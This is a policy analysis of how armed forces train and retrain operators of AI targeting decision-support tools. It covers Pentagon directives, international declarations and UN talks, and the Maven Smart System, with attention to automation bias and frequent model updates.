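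Starting early matters because design changes are easier before anyone has written the software. At that stage, moving the video next to the approve button takes only a conversation. After fielding, the same change requires new code, new tests and retraining for everyone who learned the old screen.

The instruction's breadth is also a weakness for AI systems. Its requirement to plan training over a system's life suits a vehicle that gets a new engine every ten years, but gives a programme manager little help in deciding whether operators now need a course because engineers retrained a vision model last week.

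### The directive on autonomous weapons

*DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's binding policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, is more specific about change. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012, and the latest update that the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists is from January 2023.

The directive requires testers to run regression tests when the software changes after initial operational testing. These tests repeat earlier checks to find out whether the change has broken a critical safety feature that used to work. If the change gives the weapon a new operating state, that state needs further testing. The armed services must also periodically review training, so that operators and commanders understand what the autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. This review requirement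 is the closest that any of the four documents comes to recurrent training, but it does not require people to retake the training.

The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank targets already selected, as long as the operator chooses what to engage. A vision model built into a launcher's fire control would therefore fall under the directive, but the same model probably would not if it gave target nominations to staff at a headquarters. In either setting, the model could mislabel a truck and a strike might follow.

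*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software kill chain, which links finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, with doctrine, tactics and training to match. If the Pentagon applied the current directive to such a chain, an AI-DSS for targeting would need regression tests after its software changed. It would be hard to decide what counts as part of the weapon system, because a map database or a weather forecast can also affect a strike, and engineers could not run weapons tests on every update to either.

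Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions rather than a wholesale rewrite, and warns that loose terms can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy weapons. For training purposes, a modest change might be enough. The duty to retest and retrain could apply to any software that identifies, nominates or ranks targets, which would include the vision model but not the weather forecast, whether or not lawyers call the software a weapon.

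### The manual on operational testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) partly fills the gap. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and sets binding procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, including those that are not weapons. Testing must keep pace with the model's development and continue into operations and sustainment (the stage in which a force maintains and updates a system), so a single trial before fielding is not enough.

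Much of the manual concerns data. Engineers train a model on one set of examples and tune it on a validation set. Developers and testers share a test set so that they measure the finished model consistently. Testers also keep an independent test set, which shares no examples with the other sets and is never shown to developers. It has to resemble real operations and include examples unlike those in the training data. If a model was trained on launchers in the desert, for example, the set might include launchers under snow or camouflage netting. The set is also supposed to grow over time.

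An instructor could build a good course on the test results, since they show the conditions in which the model fails. But it would be safer to teach those conditions with images from outside the test set. If a few hundred trainees see the test images, some of the images will probably reach the developers, and the set will no longer be independent.

The manual also explains why a seemingly trivial update can matter. Retraining a model on the same data can produce a different model, because training involves chance. Shrinking a model to run on smaller hardware can also change its behaviour, and testers have to consider this when a force deploys it on another platform. Analysts who move from a server at headquarters to a laptop in a vehicle may be using a slightly different model even though the screen looks the same.

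Testers must also evaluate the human-machine team. The measures include usability, accuracy, response time, how often the system performs unintended tasks, and "workload", which here means how much work the system can handle. Workload is an awkward measure for targeting because a team can raise its output by checking less. The manual separately calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which testers will need to find out how the extra output affects them.

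The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. The department intends to add both when the test procedures mature. For now, the manual covers the vision model that labels the truck but not the language model that drafts the summary in the target folder. The gap grows as the department adopts more generative AI. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. If those agents run on language models, as most current agents do, the manual's procedures do not cover the fastest-changing part of the system.

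| Document | Does it bind? | Does it cover decision support? | What follows a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO framework on human-systems integration | No | Yes | Advice for testers, with no duty to retest or retrain |
| DoD Instruction 5000.95 | Yes | Yes, as acquired equipment | A general duty to plan training over the system's life |
| DoD Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Only as part of a weapon system | Regression tests, and periodic review of training |
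| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Yes | Yes, except generative AI and reinforcement learning | Testing that keeps pace with the model, including after fielding |

The manual covers retesting, and the directive covers the review of courses. Even with both in place, testers may examine the new model thoroughly without anyone telling an analyst at a headquarters what they found.

### Fewer overseers and faster updates

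Enforcing the rules also requires staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The services' own test agencies still run operational tests, but under the manual this office approves any exception for programmes on its oversight list. With half the staff, it can either review the requests less closely or take longer over them.

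The services were already short of the necessary skills. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists human-systems integration and the AI testing workforce among the Air Force's shortcomings, and compares the service to traditional companies that are just starting to adopt AI.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board cannot waive the core duty of operational testing, which is in law, but it can waive requirements that appear only in internal instructions, directives and manuals. Hegseth had also announced in November 2025 that he would replace the acquisition system that the instruction and the manual refer to, so both may need rewriting even if their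 substance is kept.

The weapons directive is under revision too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending in late July. Public reporting has not confirmed whether the department met the deadline, so anyone relying on the 2023 clauses should check for a newer version.

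DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also reverses several Biden administration oversight requirements. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked what would reduce the danger if the new version compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The annual review could help in principle, since nobody writing a directive in 2023 could anticipate the models of 2027. It will keep the policy current, but operators' knowledge needs to be updated on a separate schedule.

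Meanwhile, the operators' job may be changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine but did not publish it. NDTV reports that the new text describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, but the change would still matter for training, because someone who monitors actions that software has started is doing the supervisory job that Patriot crews had. A course for analysts who build nominations themselves would not prepare them for that job.

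### Training people and software as one team

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review written with the US Air Force in mind, recommends training people and AI as a unit. Most military courses teach only the person and leave the software to engineers.

To use a system well, operators must be able to predict roughly what it will do next, which requires an accurate mental model of it (a working idea of how it behaves). A lecture can outline that model, but most of the detail comes from practice in which the system sometimes fails. The National Academies therefore want structured simulations with disruptions, edge cases and events that nobody has seen before. An analyst who has watched the model lose a launcher under netting understands that limitation better than one who has only seen "camouflage" listed on a slide.

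The National Academies also suggest that staff use the quiet hours before a mission to examine how the system reaches its outputs, and those after it to compare what the system showed with what was really there. This seems to suit targeting, since planned strikes leave more time than air defence does. It would also give commanders a reason to attend, because a debrief about the truck has to include whoever approved the strike.

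Individual courses miss problems that arise in teams. One analyst may know that the model performs poorly in rain, while the officer who reads the folder does not. Two systems may fail in different ways, so staff who move between them can expect the wrong failures. Training the whole staff on the software they will use gives them a chance to discover these problems in an exercise.

The National Academies say considerable research is still needed on how to train human-AI teams. Studies of human teams are a starting point, but software doesn't share a human colleague's motives or common sense. The word "team" is therefore a little risky, because people tend to give teammates the benefit of the doubt, which is unwarranted for a vision model. An armed force can adopt joint exercises and after-action reviews without asking anyone to think of the software as a colleague.

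### Testing with operators during development

The US Air Force tried something close to this in 2025, in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second trial, near Las Vegas, software teams from industry and the Air Force worked alongside military battle managers, who decide which aircraft or other assets to send against a problem. The developers built tools to suggest which assets to send, and the battle managers used them in simulated missions with the developers in the room, so they could explain in person why a suggestion made no sense.

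According to the Air Force, the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without them. But Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who took part in the wider programme, said that not all of the software's options were viable. The Air Force later said the software's error rate was on par with that of the human teams.

Even at the same error rate, producing more options changes the battle manager's job. If one in ten options is unworkable, a human team that produces 3 per problem will give the battle manager a bad one every few problems, while software that produces 90 will give nine at once. Checking all 90 for a minute each would take an hour and a half, which defeats the purpose of generating them in ten seconds. The staff will look only at the options the software ranks highest, so the next trial should test whether they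 notice when the top option is unworkable.

DASH is still a good model for the development stage, because complaints reach people who can act on them. But it doesn't provide evidence about sustained use, because the battle managers had the developers beside them during a short trial. A captain who inherits the finished tool two years and a dozen updates later will have a manual and perhaps a help desk instead of developers on hand.

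### A lifecycle plan for one system

A plan for that captain could look like the table below. It is for a fictional AI-DSS called Larch, which marks vehicles in drone video and ranks them for 40 analysts at a divisional headquarters. No Pentagon document prescribes this plan. It lists the duties discussed above in the order they would arise in a programme.

| Stage | HSI task | Training task | Event that triggers a repeat | Evidence to keep |
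|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Watch analysts work without software, then set a limit on nominations per reviewer | List the judgements they must make and the experience each one takes | New mission, such as moving targets | Task analysis, and the name of whoever set the limit |
| Design | Try several displays with working analysts | Draft lessons around known failures | New screen or approval step | Errors made on each display |
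| Testing | Compare analysts alone, Larch alone and both together | Try the course on analysts who did not help design Larch | New type of model, or a failed test | Scores by terrain, weather and vehicle type |
| Fielding | Check staffing and shift lengths at the headquarters | Qualify each analyst, then the staff as a team | Staff rotation | Date and software version of each qualification |
| Sustainment | Track review times, rejections and errors found after strikes | Practise regularly with Larch switched off | New data feed, or a sharp fall in rejections | Logs, and notes from debriefs |
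| Update | Run the old and new models on the same video | Brief analysts on changed errors, then test them with planted ones | Model update | Both sets of results, and the name of whoever released the update |
| Redeployment | Retest on local video and check the no-strike list | Practise with local vehicles, terrain and protected sites | New theatre or season | Local test results and fresh qualifications |
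| Retirement | Plan for the gap before a successor arrives | Explain which habits will not carry over | Arrival of the successor | Archive of Larch's known errors |

New data feeds usually get too little attention. Suppose engineers connect Larch to a second source of vehicle positions that draws on the same drone video, and analysts start treating matching reports as confirmation. The model and the screen have not changed, so an update rule based only on model changes would not trigger training.

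When staff rotate, each newcomer has to qualify individually, and once enough of the team has changed, it should exercise together again. If 3 of the 40 analysts leave and are replaced each month, a quarter of the staff is new after about three and a half months. A commander could schedule a team exercise at that point, or sooner if the officer who approves targets is replaced.

When a new model arrives, engineers would first run the old and new versions on the same video. They might find that the new one makes fewer errors overall but mistakes farm sprayers for launchers, which the old one did not. Instructors would brief the analysts on the sprayers, and each analyst would then review a batch of nominations that contains 20 planted errors.

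An analyst who catches 80 per cent of errors over the long run will average 16 out of 20, but chance alone will often produce a 14 or an 18, so neither score is enough evidence to fail or praise someone. The 40 analysts together make 800 such judgements, so the unit's overall rate is much steadier, provided that instructors spread different errors across the group. If that rate fell from 80 per cent to 65, the commander would have good reason to go back to the old model until the analysts had practised more.

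### The cost of going slower

Officials who want faster fielding have a serious case, because soldiers can die without a tool that is still being tested, and a model may be obsolete before a long trial ends. Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone weapons in a September 2026 memo. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

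The memo does not cover AI-DSS. It defines a delivery as successful only if operators can use the equipment lawfully and safely, which includes being trained to do so. By that definition, a headquarters that receives a new model before its analysts understand it has not yet gained a capability.

One reply to the objection is that early testing saves time later. The Department of Defense guidebook says that testing human-systems integration and calibrated trust is critical to avoiding costly rework. This is plausible, and the Patriot story fits it, but the guidebook offers it as a rationale, and the size of the saving will differ between programmes. An official under pressure to field a system this month may also reasonably answer that someone else's budget will cover the rework.

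A better reply is to keep the repeat training proportionate. Larch's 40 analysts work a total of about 800 days a month. If every monthly update required a two-day course, they would lose 80 of those days, or 10 per cent, and their commander would soon look for a way round the rule. A 90-minute briefing and check for each analyst would take 60 hours, or seven and a half working days. If 6 analysts then needed another day of practice, the total would be 13.5 days, less than 2 per cent. The analysts could repeat the full course only when they moved to a new theatre, took on a new mission or the unit's score fell.

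This still leaves open who decides whether a change is material. Engineers will tend to judge by how much of the software they altered, but an update that looks small to them can look large to an analyst who has never seen a sprayer marked as a launcher. The planted-error check could settle this, because it measures the effect on the people who have to catch the mistakes. However, it would have to happen before the new model goes live, and a 30-day target for deploying new models leaves little time for it.

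## Training duties in international declarations and allied policy

The United States has also promised other governments that it will train the people who use its military AI. The promise is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States drafted, unveiled in The Hague in February 2023 and invited other states to endorse. Unlike the Pentagon's weapons directive, the declaration covers decision support as well as weapons. But it is not legally binding, and it sets no interval for repeating the training.

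### The training clause

Under Clause G of the declaration, governments should train the people who use military AI or approve its use to understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" about using it. The training should also reduce the risk of automation bias.

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) is a clause-by-clause commentary on the declaration. Steene advises the Pentagon on autonomous weapons policy and helped develop the declaration, so the commentary is a better guide to what the drafters meant than to how well the clauses work. It applies clause G to operators and commanders, and confirms that "military AI capabilities" include decision support systems, intelligence software and even payroll.

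In the case of the truck beside the warehouse, clause G clearly covers the analyst who reviews the vision model's label and the commander who lets the headquarters use the model. It is less clear whether the clause covers the board member who validates the target, because that officer neither operates the model nor approves its use, and sees the label only as a typed sentence in a folder. A government that wanted to save money could leave the whole board out of the course and still claim to follow the clause.

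The clause is stricter about content because it requires knowledge of the particular system, so a general lecture on neural networks would not be enough. An analyst would have to learn, for example, that the model misses launchers under camouflage netting.

Steene and Jenks expect such knowledge to reduce automation bias. It probably helps, but an analyst who knows that the model fails in snow can still approve its output on a snowy image at the end of a shift, with forty more images in the queue. The declaration has no clause on staffing, review time or screen design, which partly determine whether analysts can apply their training. Good judgement also includes accepting sound advice, but the declaration doesn't mention algorithm aversion.

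The declaration is more explicit about repeating tests than about repeating training. Under clause I, governments should test military AI across its entire lifecycle and, if the software keeps learning or updating, make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Clause G, which covers training, has no such wording. The declaration's introduction does call for its measures at relevant stages throughout the lifecycle, so a government could reasonably conclude that it must repeat the training, but another could train each person once and consider that enough.

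The loose wording is defensible because a compulsory yearly course would be excessive for a payroll clerk and too little for an analyst whose model changes every month. Steene and Jenks think testing and safeguards should become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. The same principle would give targeting staff the most training, but clause G leaves each government to work that out.

### Endorsements without inspections

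Steene and Jenks report that 32 states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put the number at 47 later that month. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives 54 for March 2024, when the endorsing states met and planned three working groups. That count is now more than two years old. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that China was not among the endorsing states in November 2023.

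Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures. They decide what is appropriate, and nobody inspects them. Clause F requires methods and documentation to be transparent, but only to a state's own defence personnel. Steene and Jenks stress that the clause gives outsiders no right to audit.

Suppose a ministry trains all 40 analysts in January on Larch, the fictional targeting system from the lifecycle plan, and engineers then update the system every month. In October the ministry can truthfully report that it has trained everyone, even if none of them has been trained on the nine later versions. A more useful figure would be the share of analysts who have passed a check on the version now in service, which in this case is zero.

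The ministry would have good reason to keep some results secret. If it announced that analysts miss one fake launcher in five, an enemy could estimate how many decoys to build. The share of analysts with a current qualification and the rule that triggers a new check reveal much less. Endorsing states could publish both without waiting for an inspection system that few of them would accept.

### Automation bias in the talks on autonomous weapons

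Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked from a draft that its chair kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December version of that draft, covers only LAWS but describes how people work with them in more detail than the declaration does.

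Under this draft, states should train operators and those in the responsible chain of command, provide understandable human-machine interfaces, and take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The duties to train people and to counter automation bias apply before deployment and, where applicable, throughout the lifecycle. That comes closer to requiring recurrent training than clause G does, but the draft sets no interval for it.

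The declaration offers training as the remedy for automation bias, while the UN draft leaves the choice of measures open. Under the draft, a government could provide a clearer display, add reviewers or limit nominations per shift. The draft's approach suits the problem better, because training cannot make up for a lack of review time.

But the draft does not cover most AI-DSS. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. This excludes a vision model that flags a truck for an analyst.

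The automation-bias paragraph therefore leaves out operators of decision-support systems, who may need it most. A commander can trust an autonomous weapon too much when choosing where to activate it, and a supervisor can be too slow to switch it off. But a reviewer can accept a label without checking it at every nomination, and there may be 1,000 of them to work through. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the paragraph but wanted states to discuss when the risk arises and how to prevent it. Nadibaidze and colleagues had warned in 2024 that the focus on autonomous weapons overshadowed other military uses of AI that might be more influential.

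The draft also does not require retraining when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, although it calls for a legal review in that case. At a consultation in January 2026, a few participants proposed that developments and modifications to AI systems must lead to new training and technical support, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Linking training to the legal review would add little paperwork because lawyers already have to identify the major changes. But it could miss smaller changes, such as the update that made Larch mistake farm sprayers for launchers.

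A commitment to mitigate bias may also leave a gap in training. The draft treats automation bias, such as an analyst accepting a model's labels without looking, separately from unintended bias, such as that in a data set made up mostly of one country's trucks. NATO's principle on bias mitigation, which Steene and Jenks quote, concerns unintended bias in AI applications and data sets. An ally could go a long way towards meeting it by improving its data, without training its analysts.

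As the talks neared their end, several groups urged governments not to weaken the text. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked them to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. The ICRC defended the lifecycle paragraphs in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and singled out testing in realistic and variable conditions but not training.

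The Red Cross has separately advised that decision-support software must not replace human judgement. This advice is not binding, but following it depends on training, because if an officer does not know enough to question how the software has labelled a truck, the software has in effect replaced the officer's judgement.

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair said the report included a broad range of measures to reduce risk over a weapon's lifecycle. Austria's delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had demanded at the last minute. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated the day before adoption. Anyone relying on the December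 wording about training or automation bias should therefore check it against the final report.

Governments also disagree about how much the agreed text should commit them to. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it could join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. In November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). Even a treaty in 2028 would not cover the analyst and the truck if it kept the December definition.

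### The REAIM summits and British policy

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover decision support. About 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Under the blueprint, relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs of military AI. Calibrated trust would have been a better goal, since analysts can trust a system too much, as when they believe every label it produces.

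At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a document that includes training and education for people who operate military AI. The United States and China did not endorse it.

Unlike an international summit, a defence ministry can give orders to its own staff. Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024 to put into practice ethical principles it had adopted in 2022. Those principles require people to be suitably trained and competent to operate or understand AI tools, and the understanding they need depends on their role. Designers must also build in ways to understand the system's output. A separate policy, JSP 912, covers human factors integration, the British counterpart to much of HSI.

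The British wording better covers the board member who reads the target folder, who never uses the model but has to understand its output. Designers could help by keeping the model's confidence score and the image's date in the folder, so that the typed sentence doesn't look more certain than the original label.

JSP 936 also gives the major parts of the ministry a Responsible AI Senior Officer, so a named person is accountable. However, an officer who oversees AI across a whole service is unlikely to hear that a recent update has started mislabelling farm sprayers. Someone closer to the analysts has to notice the change and call for retraining, and the 2022 principles do not specify an interval or event that would require it.

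| Instrument | Binding? | Covers AI-DSS? | Training | Repetition | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes | On the particular system, for people who use it or approve its use | No explicit duty | States choose what to publish |
| UN expert group's draft (December 2025) | No | No, unless part of an autonomous weapon | For operators and the responsible chain of command | Across the lifecycle "as applicable", with no interval | States investigate their own incidents |
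| REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) | No | Yes | Personnel should understand the outputs | No interval | No inspections |
| UK principles (2022), applied by JSP 936 | Inside the ministry | Yes | Suited to each person's role | No interval in the principles | Senior officers inside the ministry |

### What armed forces teach

The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy sorts people into six groups: those who lead AI work, drive it, create it, facilitate it, embed it in other systems or employ it. Courses range from open online lessons and small live sessions to a final project on the job. The division makes sense because a general who decides whether to buy a model needs different lessons from an analyst who uses it. But a course for everyone who employs AI can't cover how a particular model misclassifies cranes as launchers, so users need a further course on their own system.

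Japan's air force also emphasises AI literacy education. The country's first defence policy on AI (July 2024) describes AI as an aid to human judgement and acknowledges its errors and biases. In the United States, Stanford University runs an AI boot camp for congressional staff. Academic studies of AI literacy training cover journalists, doctors, librarians and construction workers, but seldom intelligence analysts or the leaders who read their reports, so it is hard to tell whether the courses suit the people who handle targets.

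A good basic course would at least explain why one accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose an area contains 150 launchers, and a model labels 100 objects as launchers, 90 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 90 per cent, but its recall, the share of launchers it finds, is only 60 per cent. A commander who has heard only the first figure knows to expect 10 wrong labels but may not know that the model missed 60 launchers. People have more chances to make commission errors when precision is low and omission errors when recall is low.

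Some training uses games and stories. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, participants act as American and Chinese leaders and decide how to use new AI capabilities. Britain's defence laboratory commissioned fiction about future threats, including a story in which over-eager commanders break the rules of warfare while experimenting with AI. Such exercises are good for discussing strategy and questioning assumptions, but they don't give operators practice at telling a launcher from a crane. A list of courses and games also cannot show whether participants catch more wrong labels.

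Senior officials are the hardest to train because they have little time. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, recommended short expert briefings immediately before important national security decisions that rest on AI-enriched intelligence. These would refresh officials' knowledge when they need it and could cover the current version of the software. But the institute proposed making the briefings optional, which means the most confident officials could skip them.

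### Why courses may not be enough

A course on AI may also make people overconfident about spotting its mistakes, or lead them to stop looking. An analyst who does spot a mistake still needs a superior who will listen. If the commander wants a quick answer and everyone else in the room accepts the software's output, the analyst may not report the doubt.

Some researchers who study how leaders decide to go to war want to redesign institutions as well as train individuals. An AI decision-support system might warn leaders that an adversary is about to attack, and a group that already expects an attack could accept the warning too readily. The researchers propose making it routine to challenge such warnings, so that doing so does not depend on one person's courage.

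After the Chilcot inquiry criticised the flawed intelligence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a handbook, The Good Operation, which encourages staff at any level to make a "reasonable challenge". It recommends outside opinions, war games and red teams (independent groups that look for weaknesses in a plan). In 2022 the ministry also set up an office to test assumptions. These measures were not designed for AI, but a red team could examine a model's recommendation in much the same way as a human analyst's.

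Leaders can easily ignore a red team in a remote office, while one that works too closely with the planners may start to share their assumptions. Other proposals include recording who handled each piece of analysis and giving analysts standing authority to demand an explanation before they accept an output. Allies can also help, because a government that trusts the software less than its partners do may slow a joint decision. That delay is valuable when the software's warning is wrong, though it is a nuisance when the warning is right.

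Organised challenge has some historical support, but it can also make an estimate worse, especially if the challengers know which answer their superiors want. In 1976 outside experts known as Team B reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet military power, and the agency revised its figures. Later evidence suggested that Team B had exaggerated the threat. Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon office produced its own reading of the intelligence. Its head defended this as healthy criticism of the CIA, while Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support the administration's preferred policy.

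In targeting, a red team praised for every objection could become like the averse reviewer in the earlier example, who lost far more valid targets than the calibrated reviewer. A commander should therefore check how often the red team's objections are correct and how often it blocks a valid target.

The other difficulty is that a truck that has started its engine may be gone in minutes, while leaders considering a war may have days to get a second opinion. A red team could do most of its work before the shift begins, for instance by testing the identification criteria, the no-strike list and the rule for nominations that nobody has had time to review. Once the truck is moving, letting any analyst halt a nomination without asking permission may help more.

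Institutions also decide whether staff can attend the training. Suppose a headquarters has 40 analysts and needs 38 of them on duty. It can send only two at a time on a two-day course, so training everyone takes 40 working days, or about two months. If engineers update the model every month, the first analysts' training will be out of date before the last analysts start theirs.

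## Maven Smart System: training users of a system that keeps changing

Soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps learned to use Maven Smart System (MSS), an AI-DSS for targeting, in the same exercises in which engineers rebuilt it. Their training could therefore keep pace with the changes for a few years. By 2025, MSS had more than 20,000 users across the US military, few of whom are likely to have taken part in those exercises.

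### One screen for the whole targeting process

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 and turned to Palantir, a data analytics company, after Google withdrew in 2018 over employees' protests. Maven's recognition models label objects in drone and satellite imagery, and MSS displays the labels on a map together with other intelligence. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in its version in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

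In MSS, a truck beside a warehouse would appear with a yellow box around it. An analyst could confirm or correct the label, then call up a ranked list of aircraft or artillery that could hit the truck, showing the distance, fuel and time for each. After choosing one, a user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. The system's language models appear to answer typed questions, suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

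According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, staff did this work in eight or nine systems before MSS and moved detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven day to day, said people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Working on a single screen gives staff many fewer chances to copy a coordinate wrongly. It may also remove a few accidental checks, because someone who retypes a coordinate at least looks at it. Commanders decide whether staff use the time they save for closer analysis or for more targets.

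CSIS concludes that MSS can speed up decisions without reducing analytical rigour. Its account of the system relies on demonstrations, interviews, press reports and Palantir's own documents, and gives no error rates, so the conclusion is plausible but unproven.

### Soldiers and engineers in the same exercise

The corps first tried MSS in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). By 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes what happened in between, based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and a visit to one of the development exercises.

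The exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, took soldiers through the whole process of finding, checking, prioritising and striking targets. They began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers, technicians, testers and evaluators also took part. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the artillery officer who led the work in the corps, set goals for each round instead of writing a fixed list of requirements years in advance. The software went through development, testing, feedback and release every 90 days, in step with the exercises.

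In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed. They told the developers, who quickly improved its performance across different conditions. The soldiers also learned something about the algorithm's limits that they could use when the weather changed again. In a conventional programme, they might have filed a report and worked around the fault until the next contract.

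This is a fairly pure example of human-systems integration, because the same people could change the software, the procedures and the way the staff worked. It also trained the soldiers who took part. But it depended on an unusual unit with strong support from senior leaders, and on officers who understood artillery, AI and military contracts. A headquarters that receives the finished software will not have taken part in the two years of arguments that shaped it.

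General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. This measure gave the team freedom to change direction, but if efficiency means targets per hour, it also discourages displays that make analysts replay the video before accepting a label.

The suppliers changed too. At least 21 companies worked on the system, and interviewees thought the number could be as high as 70. ECS Federal, the contractor that managed them, added and dropped companies as feedback came in. An analyst could therefore see the same yellow box as last quarter, but produced by a different company's algorithm. At four releases a year, someone on a two-year posting would use eight versions.

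### Twenty people and two thousand

The most repeated claim about MSS comes from Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history and "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Two years later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worded the claim more strongly, writing that 20 people accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000.

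One group worked against practice targets in an exercise and the other fought a war, though the stronger wording suggests that they did the same job. People may approve targets more readily in an exercise, because practice targets don't hide among civilians the way real ones do and a mistake kills nobody.

The headcount is also uncertain. The figure of 20 includes only the members of the cell, not the engineers who maintained the models and the data. If a cell like this needed 100 such engineers, the ratio would fall from 100:1 to about 17:1. That would still be a remarkable saving, but an army that planned its manpower on the first ratio would be short of people.

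The comparison also doesn't count errors, whether wrong approvals or valid targets that the cells rejected or missed. One cell could approve five times as many wrong targets as the other and still have the same output. The comparison doesn't show how tired the 20 people were at the end, either.

Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour, counting rejections as well as approvals. A cell of 20 people working alone, with one person on each decision, would have 72 seconds per decision. If an analyst and an approving officer both had to review each one, they would have 36 seconds each. At that speed, requiring a human to decide every case gives little protection unless the software has already separated out the doubtful cases and someone else has time to handle them.

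A small cell is also more exposed if the software fails. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that commanders may cut people and time too far because the system works well, leaving the force less resilient. Practice with MSS switched off would maintain the 20 people's skills, but they still couldn't do the work of 2,000. They would need an advance plan for which targets to drop.

### From one corps to every command

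The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran much of the Maven programme, put the number of active users at 20,000 in 2025. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences. These commands are the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber. NATO allies also use the system. Palantir claims that the user base has doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS infers from this that there are about 80,000 users in 2026. This estimate is much less reliable than the 20,000 figure because CSIS extrapolated it from a company's claim.

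If Palantir is right about the growth, it creates a training problem. When the number of users doubles every six months, at least half of them at any time have less than six months' experience. If the number grew from 20,000 to 80,000 in a year, at least three in four users would have joined within that year. Large exercises could not train them fast enough. If each quarterly exercise trained 500 people, training 20,000 would take ten years.

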